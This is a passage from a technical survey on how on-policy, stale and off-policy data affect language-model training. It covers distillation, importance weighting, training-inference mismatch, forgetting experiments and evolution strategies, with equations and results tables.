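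On-policy distillation brings this arrangement to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a fixed teacher model, usually a stronger or more specialized one, grades every token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, give the advantage of token $y_t$ as

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

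where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the advantage is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Each token gets its own grade, whereas a checker's verdict applies to the whole answer.

Averaged over the student's own text, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this divergence penalizes the student only slightly for ignoring some of the teacher's good answers.

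The teacher has to judge partial answers that it would not have written, so it now has part of the problem that the student originally had. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) therefore first uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue text that the student began.

### Overrated actions

Offline reinforcement learning can in principle improve on the behavior in its dataset, because the data includes rewards. To do so, it has to predict what would have happened if the policy that collected the data had acted differently. Levine and colleagues call this a counterfactual query.

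Many offline methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in situation $s$. Q-learning, the classic method, fits it to the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The maximum covers every possible action $a'$, including actions that the dataset never shows in that situation, for which $Q$ is only a guess.

Suppose the data shows that one action is worth 0.5 but doesn't cover ten others, all worth 0. If the guesses for those ten have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess averages about 1.5. The learner then prefers an untried action to the one worth 0.5, and the inflated value also enters the targets for earlier situations. An online learner would try the action, get no reward and correct its estimate. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*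 (2025) points out that standard ways of stabilizing online Q-learning reduce this overestimation only slightly.

The usual solution is pessimism. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some methods keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, and others learn a value estimate that is strictly a lower bound on the true value. In the example, subtracting 2 from every guess about an untried action would lower the highest guess to about −0.5 on average, so the learner would usually keep the action worth 0.5. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the targets using actions whose value estimates are less uncertain.

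Pessimism also rules out untried actions that really are better, and it doesn't always help. When Attarian and colleagues trained on fixed data from other policies, offline methods designed to prevent overestimation had no strong advantage over simply fitting the observed outcomes. Offline preference training doesn't take a maximum over untried actions, but comparisons that leave out an answer can leave its probability undetermined, as in the case of action C.

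### Replay and asynchronous training

Between offline and fully on-policy training, a learner can reuse data it generated itself, either recently or further in the past. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes several replay buffers for language models. RLEP mixes correct answers from earlier runs into every update. ARPO, which trains agents to operate a computer's graphical interface, adds a stored success to a group of attempts only when all of them failed, because such a group would otherwise provide no learning signal.

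Asynchronous training saves time but produces stale data. If the trainer waits for every answer in a batch, one long answer can leave most of the hardware idle. An asynchronous system keeps generating text while the trainer updates the model, so each answer comes from parameters that are a few versions old. Different parts of a single answer can even come from different versions, as Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. They describe staleness as most severe in long tasks such as agentic coding, where some episodes end in minutes and others take days.

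*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from that which builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Discarding surplus answers shortens the wait but can favor short answers to easy questions.

Long answers also make stale data look worse than it is. In *DORA* (2026), a system for asynchronous training, 55.6% of answers with a staleness of 1 were correct, compared with 58.9% of fresh ones. Harder questions take longer to answer, so their answers are more often stale. The gap disappeared among questions of similar difficulty.

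This concerns the quality of the answers, and learning from them can still go wrong. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO got progressively worse as staleness increased and collapsed at a staleness of 32. The paper's method limits how far successive updates keep pushing in the same direction. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16, it reached an average accuracy of 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for synchronized training.

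### Importance weights

In principle, one can correct exactly for data from another policy. If policy $\mu$ wrote the data, the average of any quantity $f$ under the current policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}f(y)\right]$$

The importance weight of an action is its probability under the current policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the old policy $\mu$. If $\mu$ chose action C 1% of the time and $\pi$ chooses it 2% of the time, each C in the old data counts double. The formula works only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take.

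The weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, which makes it very unstable. Suppose the old policy chose between two options with equal probability at every token, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 55% and 45%. Each ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9, and its average square is 1.01. Over $T$ tokens the average squared weight is $1.01^T$, which is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000.

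*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures the damage by the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. Equal weights make it equal to the number of answers, and a single dominant weight makes it about 1. In the example, a very large batch of 100-token answers would be worth about 37% of its size, and a batch of 1,000-token answers about one part in 21,000.

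In practice, developers weight each token by its own ratio and cap the result, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token's ratio corrects for the probability of choosing that token given the preceding text, but not for the probability of reaching that text. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) restores the product of the earlier ratios, controls its variance, and uses a clipping range that depends on length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the classical guarantees of improvement for small policy changes contain an error term that grows with $T^2$, so they guarantee nothing for long answers.

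*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that in common settings the clipping stabilizes training and the importance-ratio correction is unnecessary. That is plausible when the data is only slightly stale, since the ratios are close to 1. But omitting the correction can ruin a model when the data is much older, as an experiment by Li, Zhou and Lan described below illustrates.

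### Nominally on-policy training

Most developers generate rollouts with one program, built to generate text quickly, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format that cannot represent 2.5. In that format, $(0.5+0.5)+2$ is 3, but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ is 2.

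The two programs therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities, which makes nominally on-policy training slightly off-policy. In one answer by an 8-billion-parameter model, the first program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the second assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

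*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the source of that example, isolates the effect of numerical mismatch by using a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With the matched generator, REINFORCE raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average training reward to 0.753. With the standard generator, the reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. The trainer used each batch for only one update, so the numerical mismatch was the only source of off-policy data.

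Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors accumulate. Suppose every action in the three-action example earned a reward of 1, leaving nothing to learn. On-policy, the average update would be zero. But if rounding made the generator choose C 2% of the time instead of 1%, and A 69% instead of 70%, the expected update would raise C's logit by 0.01 and lower A's by the same amount. The trainer moves toward the generator, the next synchronization copies the new parameters into the generator, and the same rounding error again makes it choose C too often. Supervised training on another model's text doesn't have this loop because its target is fixed.

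Score centering is a correction that subtracts the average of the score function under the generator's probabilities, so that a constant reward again produces no average update. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested it on a number puzzle with a 600-million-parameter model. One generator used low-precision arithmetic, and another kept the starting parameters for all 40 updates. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after on-policy training.

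| Correction | Accuracy with the low-precision generator | Accuracy with the stale generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The numerical error stayed roughly constant throughout training, and centering was enough to remove its effect. Staleness grew with every update, and any bias it left in one update enlarged the next gap. For a larger model, importance weighting began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. Li and colleagues therefore recommend giving the generator the current parameters at that point.

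Developers can also reduce the numerical error itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing the common BF16 number format with FP16, which rounds more finely, and says the switch usually takes a few lines of code. Using FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

On-policy distillation tolerates much more mismatch. Yu, Wang and colleagues measure every kind of mismatch on one scale, the KL divergence per token between the policy that wrote the text and the policy in training. The divergence was 0.0008 for a standard generator with current parameters, which adds up to 4 over 5,000 tokens. At that length, the trainer assigns a typical answer about 1/55 of the probability that the generator did.

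With a 7-billion-parameter student, distillation worked as well as usual at more than 200 times this level and failed at about 400 times. Two reinforcement learning methods failed earlier, one at about 12 times this level and the other at about 60. This is probably because a teacher's grades are zero once the student matches the teacher, regardless of where the text came from. But a correct answer earns the same reward however good the model already is, and the resulting updates cancel out only if the model samples from exactly its own probabilities.

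Some distillation methods generate all their text once, using the student before training, and still match or beat fresh sampling in many settings. Accuracy also depends on the choice of divergence. In *AsyncOPD* (2026), reverse KL divergence gave better accuracy than forward KL on fresh data but lost accuracy faster as the data became staler.

### Refreshing the data every S steps

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies RE(S), an algorithm with a single setting, $S$, that moves it between on-policy training and training on a fixed dataset. RE(S) samples outputs from the current policy and makes $S$ gradient updates on them, weighted by reward, before sampling again. It is REINFORCE without a baseline when $S=1$, and with a large $S$ it resembles rounds of self-training, such as the fine-tuning of Llama 2 on its own best answers.

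Let $\pi_b$ be the policy at the start of stage $b$, and $J_b$ its expected reward. Throughout the stage, the expected updates reduce the forward KL divergence from a fixed target to the policy. The target is the old policy reweighted by reward, $\pi_b(a)\,r(a)/J_b$, which is also what one exact round of refitting produces (about 0.66, 0.33 and 0.02 for A, B and C in the three-action example). With a separate logit for each action and a learning rate of $\eta$, each update changes the logits by

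$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,\big(\pi_b(a)\,r(a)-J_b\,\pi(a)\big)$$

At the first update of a stage, $\pi$ equals $\pi_b$, so the update is exactly the policy gradient. Later in the stage, the update differs from the policy gradient because the rewards are still weighted by the old policy, $\pi_b$. The update is zero when $\pi$ reaches the target.

If the learner never sampled again, its expected reward would stop at 0.542, up from the original 0.534, however many updates it made. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $S$, the policy converges to always choosing the best action as the number of stages grows. After an initial phase, the gap to the best expected reward shrinks in proportion to one over the total number of updates. $S$ affects only how long the initial phase lasts.

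That phase can be extremely long. Suppose there are $K\ge 3$ actions and the policy starts with a small probability $x$ of choosing the best one. On-policy training first moves toward the second-best action, as it did toward B in the example, which can reduce the best action's probability to about $x^{K-1}$. The gradient is then so small that training needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates. With $S$ of about $1/x$, it needs at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. If there are three actions and $x$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second about fifteenfold.

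The stale data helps because every target raises the best action relative to all the others. In the example, the first target multiplies the ratio of C to B by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, whereas the ordinary gradient lowers it at first. A larger $S$ gives the policy time to get close enough to the target to keep most of this gain. In simulations with 10 and 100 actions, on-policy training improved quickly and then stayed near the second-best action for a long time, while training with $S=512$ kept improving.

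These theorems assume positive average rewards, a single best action, a separate logit for each action, a small enough learning rate and exact expected updates. Using sampled updates instead of expected ones weakens the advantage. With $x=0.01$, $S=100$ and one sample per update, a stage has a 37% chance of containing no example of the best action, in which case its updates make that action less likely. The assumption of positive rewards also excludes the negative advantages that GRPO gives to wrong answers. In a test by Marek and Ryabinin, training on a fixed set of outputs was stable only when no reward was negative, because repeated updates can push the log-probability of a rejected output down without limit. Whether a larger $S$ lets language models overcome a weak start is still untested.

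For a run of 1,000 updates, $S=1{,}000$ means ordinary weighted supervised training on one dataset written by the starting model, while $S=1$ means training on a thousand small datasets, each written by a slightly different model. The same update rule covers every value in between, and there is no particular $S$ at which a fixed dataset becomes self-generated data. Most reinforcement learning on language models falls between these extremes, since even text from the latest parameters rarely comes from exactly the policy being trained.

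## What on-policy data changes in the trained model

Two models can do equally well on a new task and still differ in their other abilities. Researchers test whether on-policy data causes such differences by changing the source of the data and keeping the rest of training as constant as they can. This is difficult because data from another source often differs in quality too, and on-policy methods usually use a different loss and more computation.

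### The tandem experiment

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same arrangement with programs that play Atari video games. An active agent plays and learns in the usual way. A passive agent has the same kind of network, with different random starting parameters, and learns from the same batches in the same order, but it never chooses an action during training.

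Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent, although both trained on the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

Both agents used a form of Q-learning, which can overrate actions that rarely appear in the data, and the passive agent could not correct these errors by trying the actions. Giving the passive agent learning targets from the active agent's network removed the inflation in its values but narrowed the performance gap only slightly, so inflated targets were not the main cause of the gap.

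In another version, the researchers stopped training a good agent, let it keep playing, and trained an exact copy of it on the resulting data. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse, so it was not enough for the data to be on-policy only at the start. When 10% to 20% of a passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent narrowed substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared.

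These results don't carry over directly to language models. The policy gradient methods that developers use to train them don't estimate the values of untried actions, so they can't fail in quite this way.

### Forgetting after training on a new task

Much of the research on language models concerns forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. For supervised training, they used the same prompts with solutions from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry.

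They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers. A gently trained model forgets less but also learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and hardly changed the old scores, whereas supervised training lowered the old scores as the new one rose, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Supervised training of models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

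Some of this loss could be superficial, for example if a model answers old questions in the new task's format. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure where 1 means no change from the original model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one scored 0.56.

They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. To test it in hundreds of runs, they used a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, counting any label with the right parity as correct, so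 that a 4 could be labeled 0 or 8. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, explained 93%, and various measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the curve in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ explained 71%.

The digit task has many perfect solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. One supervised dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another took its labels from the starting network's predictions after removing the wrong ones, which gives the perfect solution closest to that network. Supervised training on this second dataset caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network that learned by imitating one trained with reinforcement learning also retained as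 much as its teacher. In this small setting, the labels mattered more than the training method.

### Fresh samples and negative examples

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary supervised training by making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate this effect from that of on-policy data.

| Source of answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
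|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised training | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference method that resembles DPO but has no reference policy. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised training. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers, so negative examples don't explain the difference. However, the fixed answers were older and also written by other models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of age and source.

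### Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem about why on-policy training should stay close to where it began. For right-or-wrong rewards, they describe training as a repetition of two steps:

$$q_t(y)=\pi_t(y\mid y\text{ is correct}),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent. Each round removes the wrong answers from the current distribution and then fits a policy to what remains. The theorem says that this converges to

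$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi\cap P^*}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct. Among the perfect policies, training finds the one nearest to the start, even without a KL penalty.

The proof assumes a finite number of outputs and an exponential family of policies, each of which gives every output some probability. It also assumes that the family contains a policy that is always correct, and that the fitting errors are zero or have a finite sum. These assumptions conflict if taken literally, because a policy that gives wrong answers some probability isn't always correct, so the theorem makes sense only as a claim about a limit that the policies approach. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family.

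Ordinary gradient steps don't satisfy the condition on the errors either. With a separate logit for each answer, each fitting error is at least as large as the policy's remaining chance of a wrong answer. Under the ordinary gradient that chance shrinks like $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so the sum of the errors is too.

In the earlier example, two correct answers start with probabilities of 10% and 5%. The nearest perfect policy keeps their ratio at 2:1 and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.15)\approx1.9$ from the starting model. Training with the ordinary gradient leaves the model giving only the more common answer, at a divergence of $\log(1/0.10)\approx2.3$. If supervised training teaches the model to always give an expert's answer that it originally gave once in a million attempts, the divergence is about 13.8. In this example, reinforcement learning misses the nearest solution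 but ends up much closer to the minimum divergence than supervised training does.

### Fixed data from the model itself

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested training on fixed answers from the starting model itself, which the four-way comparison did not include. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a number puzzle. Supervised training used correct answers from either a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or the starting model. The table shows the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. A negative number means an improvement.

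| Model and new task | Fixed answers from the larger model | Fixed answers from the starting model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

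In three of the six cases, a model forgot more after training on its own answers than after training on the larger model's, so using its own answers was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers before every pass through the questions reduced forgetting. In tests with two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge, this version of supervised training caused little or no forgetting, and its results on the new task were about as good as those from training on the larger model's answers, or better.

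Chen and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Plain REINFORCE also caused little forgetting, which suggests that GRPO's way of computing advantages isn't necessary. The REINFORCE evidence is weaker because the models also learned less. On Countdown, REINFORCE improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO.

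These results seem to contradict the digit experiment, in which training on the starting network's own correct labels caused the least forgetting. A likely explanation is that the samples in the two experiments differ in how well they represent the distribution they come from. A digit has only ten possible labels, but a question has an enormous number of possible answers, and Chen and colleagues sampled five. Repeated passes over a few texts keep making those particular texts more likely. With fresh samples, a model that already answers everything correctly receives updates that cancel out on average. The learning rate also matters, since a lower one reduced forgetting in supervised training but led to a smaller gain on the new task.

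The KL divergence was also a weaker predictor here. Its correlation with forgetting across all models, tasks and methods was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. This may be partly because the comparison pools tasks with very different typical divergences. But even on Countdown alone, the Qwen model had a slightly lower divergence when it learned from the larger model's answers than from its own, and it forgot considerably more.

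Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimizes. In a simulation, they represented old and new skills as separate bell curves. Minimizing the reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, shifted the curve for the new skill and left the curve for the old skill largely intact. Minimizing the forward KL, as supervised training does, also drew probability away from the old skill. But when the model had only one curve for both skills, the reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than the forward KL. The reverse KL also caused forgetting in the two-curve model when the new skill was far from anything the model could already do.

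### Refreshing the model's own answers

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of fresh data, using it to train models to reason more briefly. At each step, the current model writes eight answers per question and receives a supervised update on the correct ones that are no longer than 3,500 tokens. This amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average answer length on five mathematics benchmarks from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

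For a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared this with a variant that collected the data for 50 steps at once, trained on it and repeated the cycle seven times. The sampling, the filter and the number of questions were the same. The variant shortened answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. The model wrote all the answers and the same filter judged them, so neither the source of the data nor the reward can explain this result. But the comparison covers only one model on one benchmark. The acceptable delay probably also depends on the task, because Chen and colleagues prevented most forgetting while generating new answers only once per pass through thousands of questions.

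Even fresh answers can be off-policy if the sampling procedure changes the model's probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier during sampling. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, Zhao and colleagues found that answers became too short and accuracy fell, sometimes to the point of collapse. Training was also unstable at 1.2 and 1.5. Low temperatures create the same loop as rounding errors in the text generator, but with a much larger distortion. But temperature also changes how varied and accurate the samples are, so these results don't isolate the effect of off-policy data.

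Preference training may need fresh data less often. In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), two multilingual models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, each wrote 64 answers per prompt. A reward model scored the answers, and the models were trained with DPO on pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. On benchmarks in seven languages, the average score for a language rose by up to 3.6 points and fell by at most 1.3. The gains were smaller with off-policy answers, and collecting new answers during training brought no further improvement.

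The source of the answers thus made a difference, even though in theory it need not affect DPO's optimum. The same experiments tested supervised training on each model's own best-scoring answers, which lowered the smaller model's score in Italian by more than 10 points. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because supervised training used a learning rate 40 times as high and had no reference policy to limit how far the model moved.

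### Stale data with a different objective

Some objectives tolerate much staler data than GRPO's does. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the same equation between rewards and the optimal policy as DPO, but use the policy that wrote the data, $\mu$, as the reference. Their method, OAPL, minimizes the squared error in this equation,

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-r(y)+V\Big)^2$$

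where $V$ is the term $\beta\log Z$, which they estimate from a group of answers. OAPL needs no importance weights. After a set number of updates, the current model becomes the new $\mu$, and the method discards the old answers.

If $\mu$ answers a question correctly half the time and $\beta=1$, then $V\approx0.62$, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each correct answer 1.46 times its probability under $\mu$ and each wrong answer 0.54 times. Once the model reaches these ratios, the same data no longer changes it, unlike with updates that keep lowering the probability of a rejected answer for as long as it stays in the data.

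OAPL did better than importance-weighted GRPO on three sets of competition mathematics problems. In programming, it matched or beat DeepCoder, a published model trained with a version of GRPO, while generating about a third as many answers during training. OAPL worked even when the policy that generated the data was 400 updates behind the one being trained.

These results show that reinforcement learning can succeed without strictly on-policy data. But OAPL also changed the loss, and DeepCoder's recipe differed in other ways, so the results don't show that stale data is as good as fresh data under the same loss. The stale answers also came from an earlier version of the learner, and the loss kept the learner close to that version.

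### Expert solutions rewritten for the learner

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, instead rewrote expert data to resemble the learner's own output. The model is given the expert's solution and writes its own version. It then repeatedly picks a random point in its text, discards everything after it and writes a new continuation, still with access to the expert's solution. It keeps the new version if it would have been more likely to produce it than the old one without seeing the expert's solution. This approximates the starting model's distribution restricted to solutions equivalent to the expert's. Filtering the model's own attempts would give a similar result, but only for problems it can already solve occasionally. Between 94% and 96% of the rewritten solutions were correct.

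Karan and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training on these solutions with on-policy methods. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes the expert's solution. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "other skills" is an average over older benchmarks.

| Task and model | Before training | Original expert solutions | Rewritten solutions | On-policy self-distillation | GRPO |
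|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen 7B | 34.3 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 61.8 | Not tested |
| Other skills | 59.7 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 56.8 | Not tested |
| Mathematics, Qwen 3B | 31.5 | 24.3 | 49.5 | 26.7 | 45.7 |
| Other skills | 42.2 | 38.9 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Medicine, Qwen 7B | 35.3 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 46.6 | Not tested |
| Other skills | 59.7 | 35.3 | 51.6 | 50.1 | Not tested |
| Chemistry, Olmo 7B | 32.8 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 59.7 | Not tested |
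| Other skills | 60.1 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 | Not tested |

The rewritten solutions beat the originals in every row. Their results against the on-policy methods are more mixed, since self-distillation produced slightly more learning in medicine and with Olmo.

The comparison with GRPO is uneven. GRPO learned from whether its final answers were correct, while the rewritten solutions contained information from complete expert solutions. Karan and colleagues also tuned the settings for supervised training but used default settings for GRPO. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, since by their formula a solution of the maximum length requires more than 100,000 generated tokens.

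Better writing is unlikely to explain the benefit of the rewritten solutions. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on chemistry solutions rewritten for Olmo, it reached 57.3% accuracy, compared with 61.8% when it trained on the original expert solutions. The Olmo and Qwen versions were both about 94% correct, so errors don't explain the gap. An equal mix of original solutions and solutions rewritten for Qwen gave 62.1%, and accuracy tended to rise as more rounds of rewriting brought the data closer to Qwen's own distribution. How closely the data resembles a particular learner's own output seems to matter more than who first solved the problem. Karan and colleagues finished all the rewriting before the first update, so the learner doesn't have to produce the data during training.

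## Evolution strategies and population-based training

Evolution strategies and population-based training compare whole models, each with its own parameter settings, whereas rewriting an expert's solutions or refreshing a model's own answers trains one model at a time. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and uses the scores to decide how to change the original. In population-based training, several models train in parallel, and weak ones are periodically replaced with copies of strong ones. Both methods usually score models on answers or games that the models generate themselves.

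### The update and its objective

Let $F(\theta)$ be the score of the model with parameters $\theta$, such as the share of puzzles it solves. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version of the method that repeats three steps:

- Draw $N$ random vectors $\varepsilon_i$, each with one standard normal number per parameter.
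- Build the copies $\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation, and score each one.
- Change the parameters by the score-weighted average of the perturbations:

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The learner then discards all $N$ copies and draws new ones around the new parameters.

To see what this update climbs, treat each copy $\tilde\theta=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ as a random draw from a normal distribution centered on $\theta$. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, so the gradient of the log-density with respect to $\theta$ is $(\tilde\theta-\theta)/\sigma^2=\varepsilon/\sigma$. The identity behind REINFORCE then gives

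$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big]$$

An evolution strategy is REINFORCE applied to sampled parameter settings instead of sampled outputs. On average, it follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, $F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]$, which is the mean score over random perturbations of $\theta$. The score $F$ can be discontinuous, as can the reward in REINFORCE.

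Smoothing can change which parameters are best. Suppose a model has one parameter and $\sigma=1$. At its center, a peak of height 1 and width 0.2 has a smoothed score of 0.08, because 92% of the copies fall outside it, while a plateau of height 0.6 and width 4 has a smoothed score of 0.57. If $F$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, though, the smoothed objective is still a fixed function of the parameters, like expected reward.

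### Averaging and keeping the winner

The learner that searched for the bottom of a parabola by drawing values of $w$ was running an evolution strategy with one parameter. In this example, the score is again $F(w)=-\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, $\sigma$ and the learning rate are both 1, and each round happens to draw the perturbations 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

| Perturbation | Copy, starting from 2 | Score | Copy, starting from 4.8 | Score |
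|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 2 | −4.5 | 4.8 | −0.02 |
| +1 | 3 | −2 | 5.8 | −0.32 |
| +0.5 | 2.5 | −3.125 | 5.3 | −0.045 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −6.125 | 4.3 | −0.245 |
| −1 | 1 | −8 | 3.8 | −0.72 |

From $w=2$, multiplying each score by its perturbation and averaging gives a slope estimate of 1.875, so the learner moves to 3.875. The estimate is below the true slope of 3 because the squares of these four perturbations average 0.625, whereas those of standard normal draws average 1. A learner that keeps only the winner also makes progress, moving to 3.

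From $w=4.8$, all four copies score below the original. The weighted average is still positive, at 0.125, and moves the learner to 4.925, improving its score from −0.02 to −0.003. A learner that keeps only the best copy moves to 5.3, where it scores worse than before. In the next round the best copy is at 4.8 again, so the learner alternates between the two values forever. If the original is also a candidate, it scores best in every round and the learner stays at 4.8.

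Keeping the winner is selection in the ordinary sense, and it can improve on the original only if at least one copy beats it. Averaging can do so even when none does, as long as some copies perform better than others. It moves to a new setting, 4.925, that none of the copies used.

### Exploring in parameters or in actions

Policy gradient methods explore by varying actions. When GRPO samples 16 answers to a question, the parameters are the same for all of them, and the answers differ because the model picks tokens at random. An evolution strategy explores by perturbing the parameters, so each copy is a different model. A copy can act without any randomness, and its perturbation affects every step it takes.

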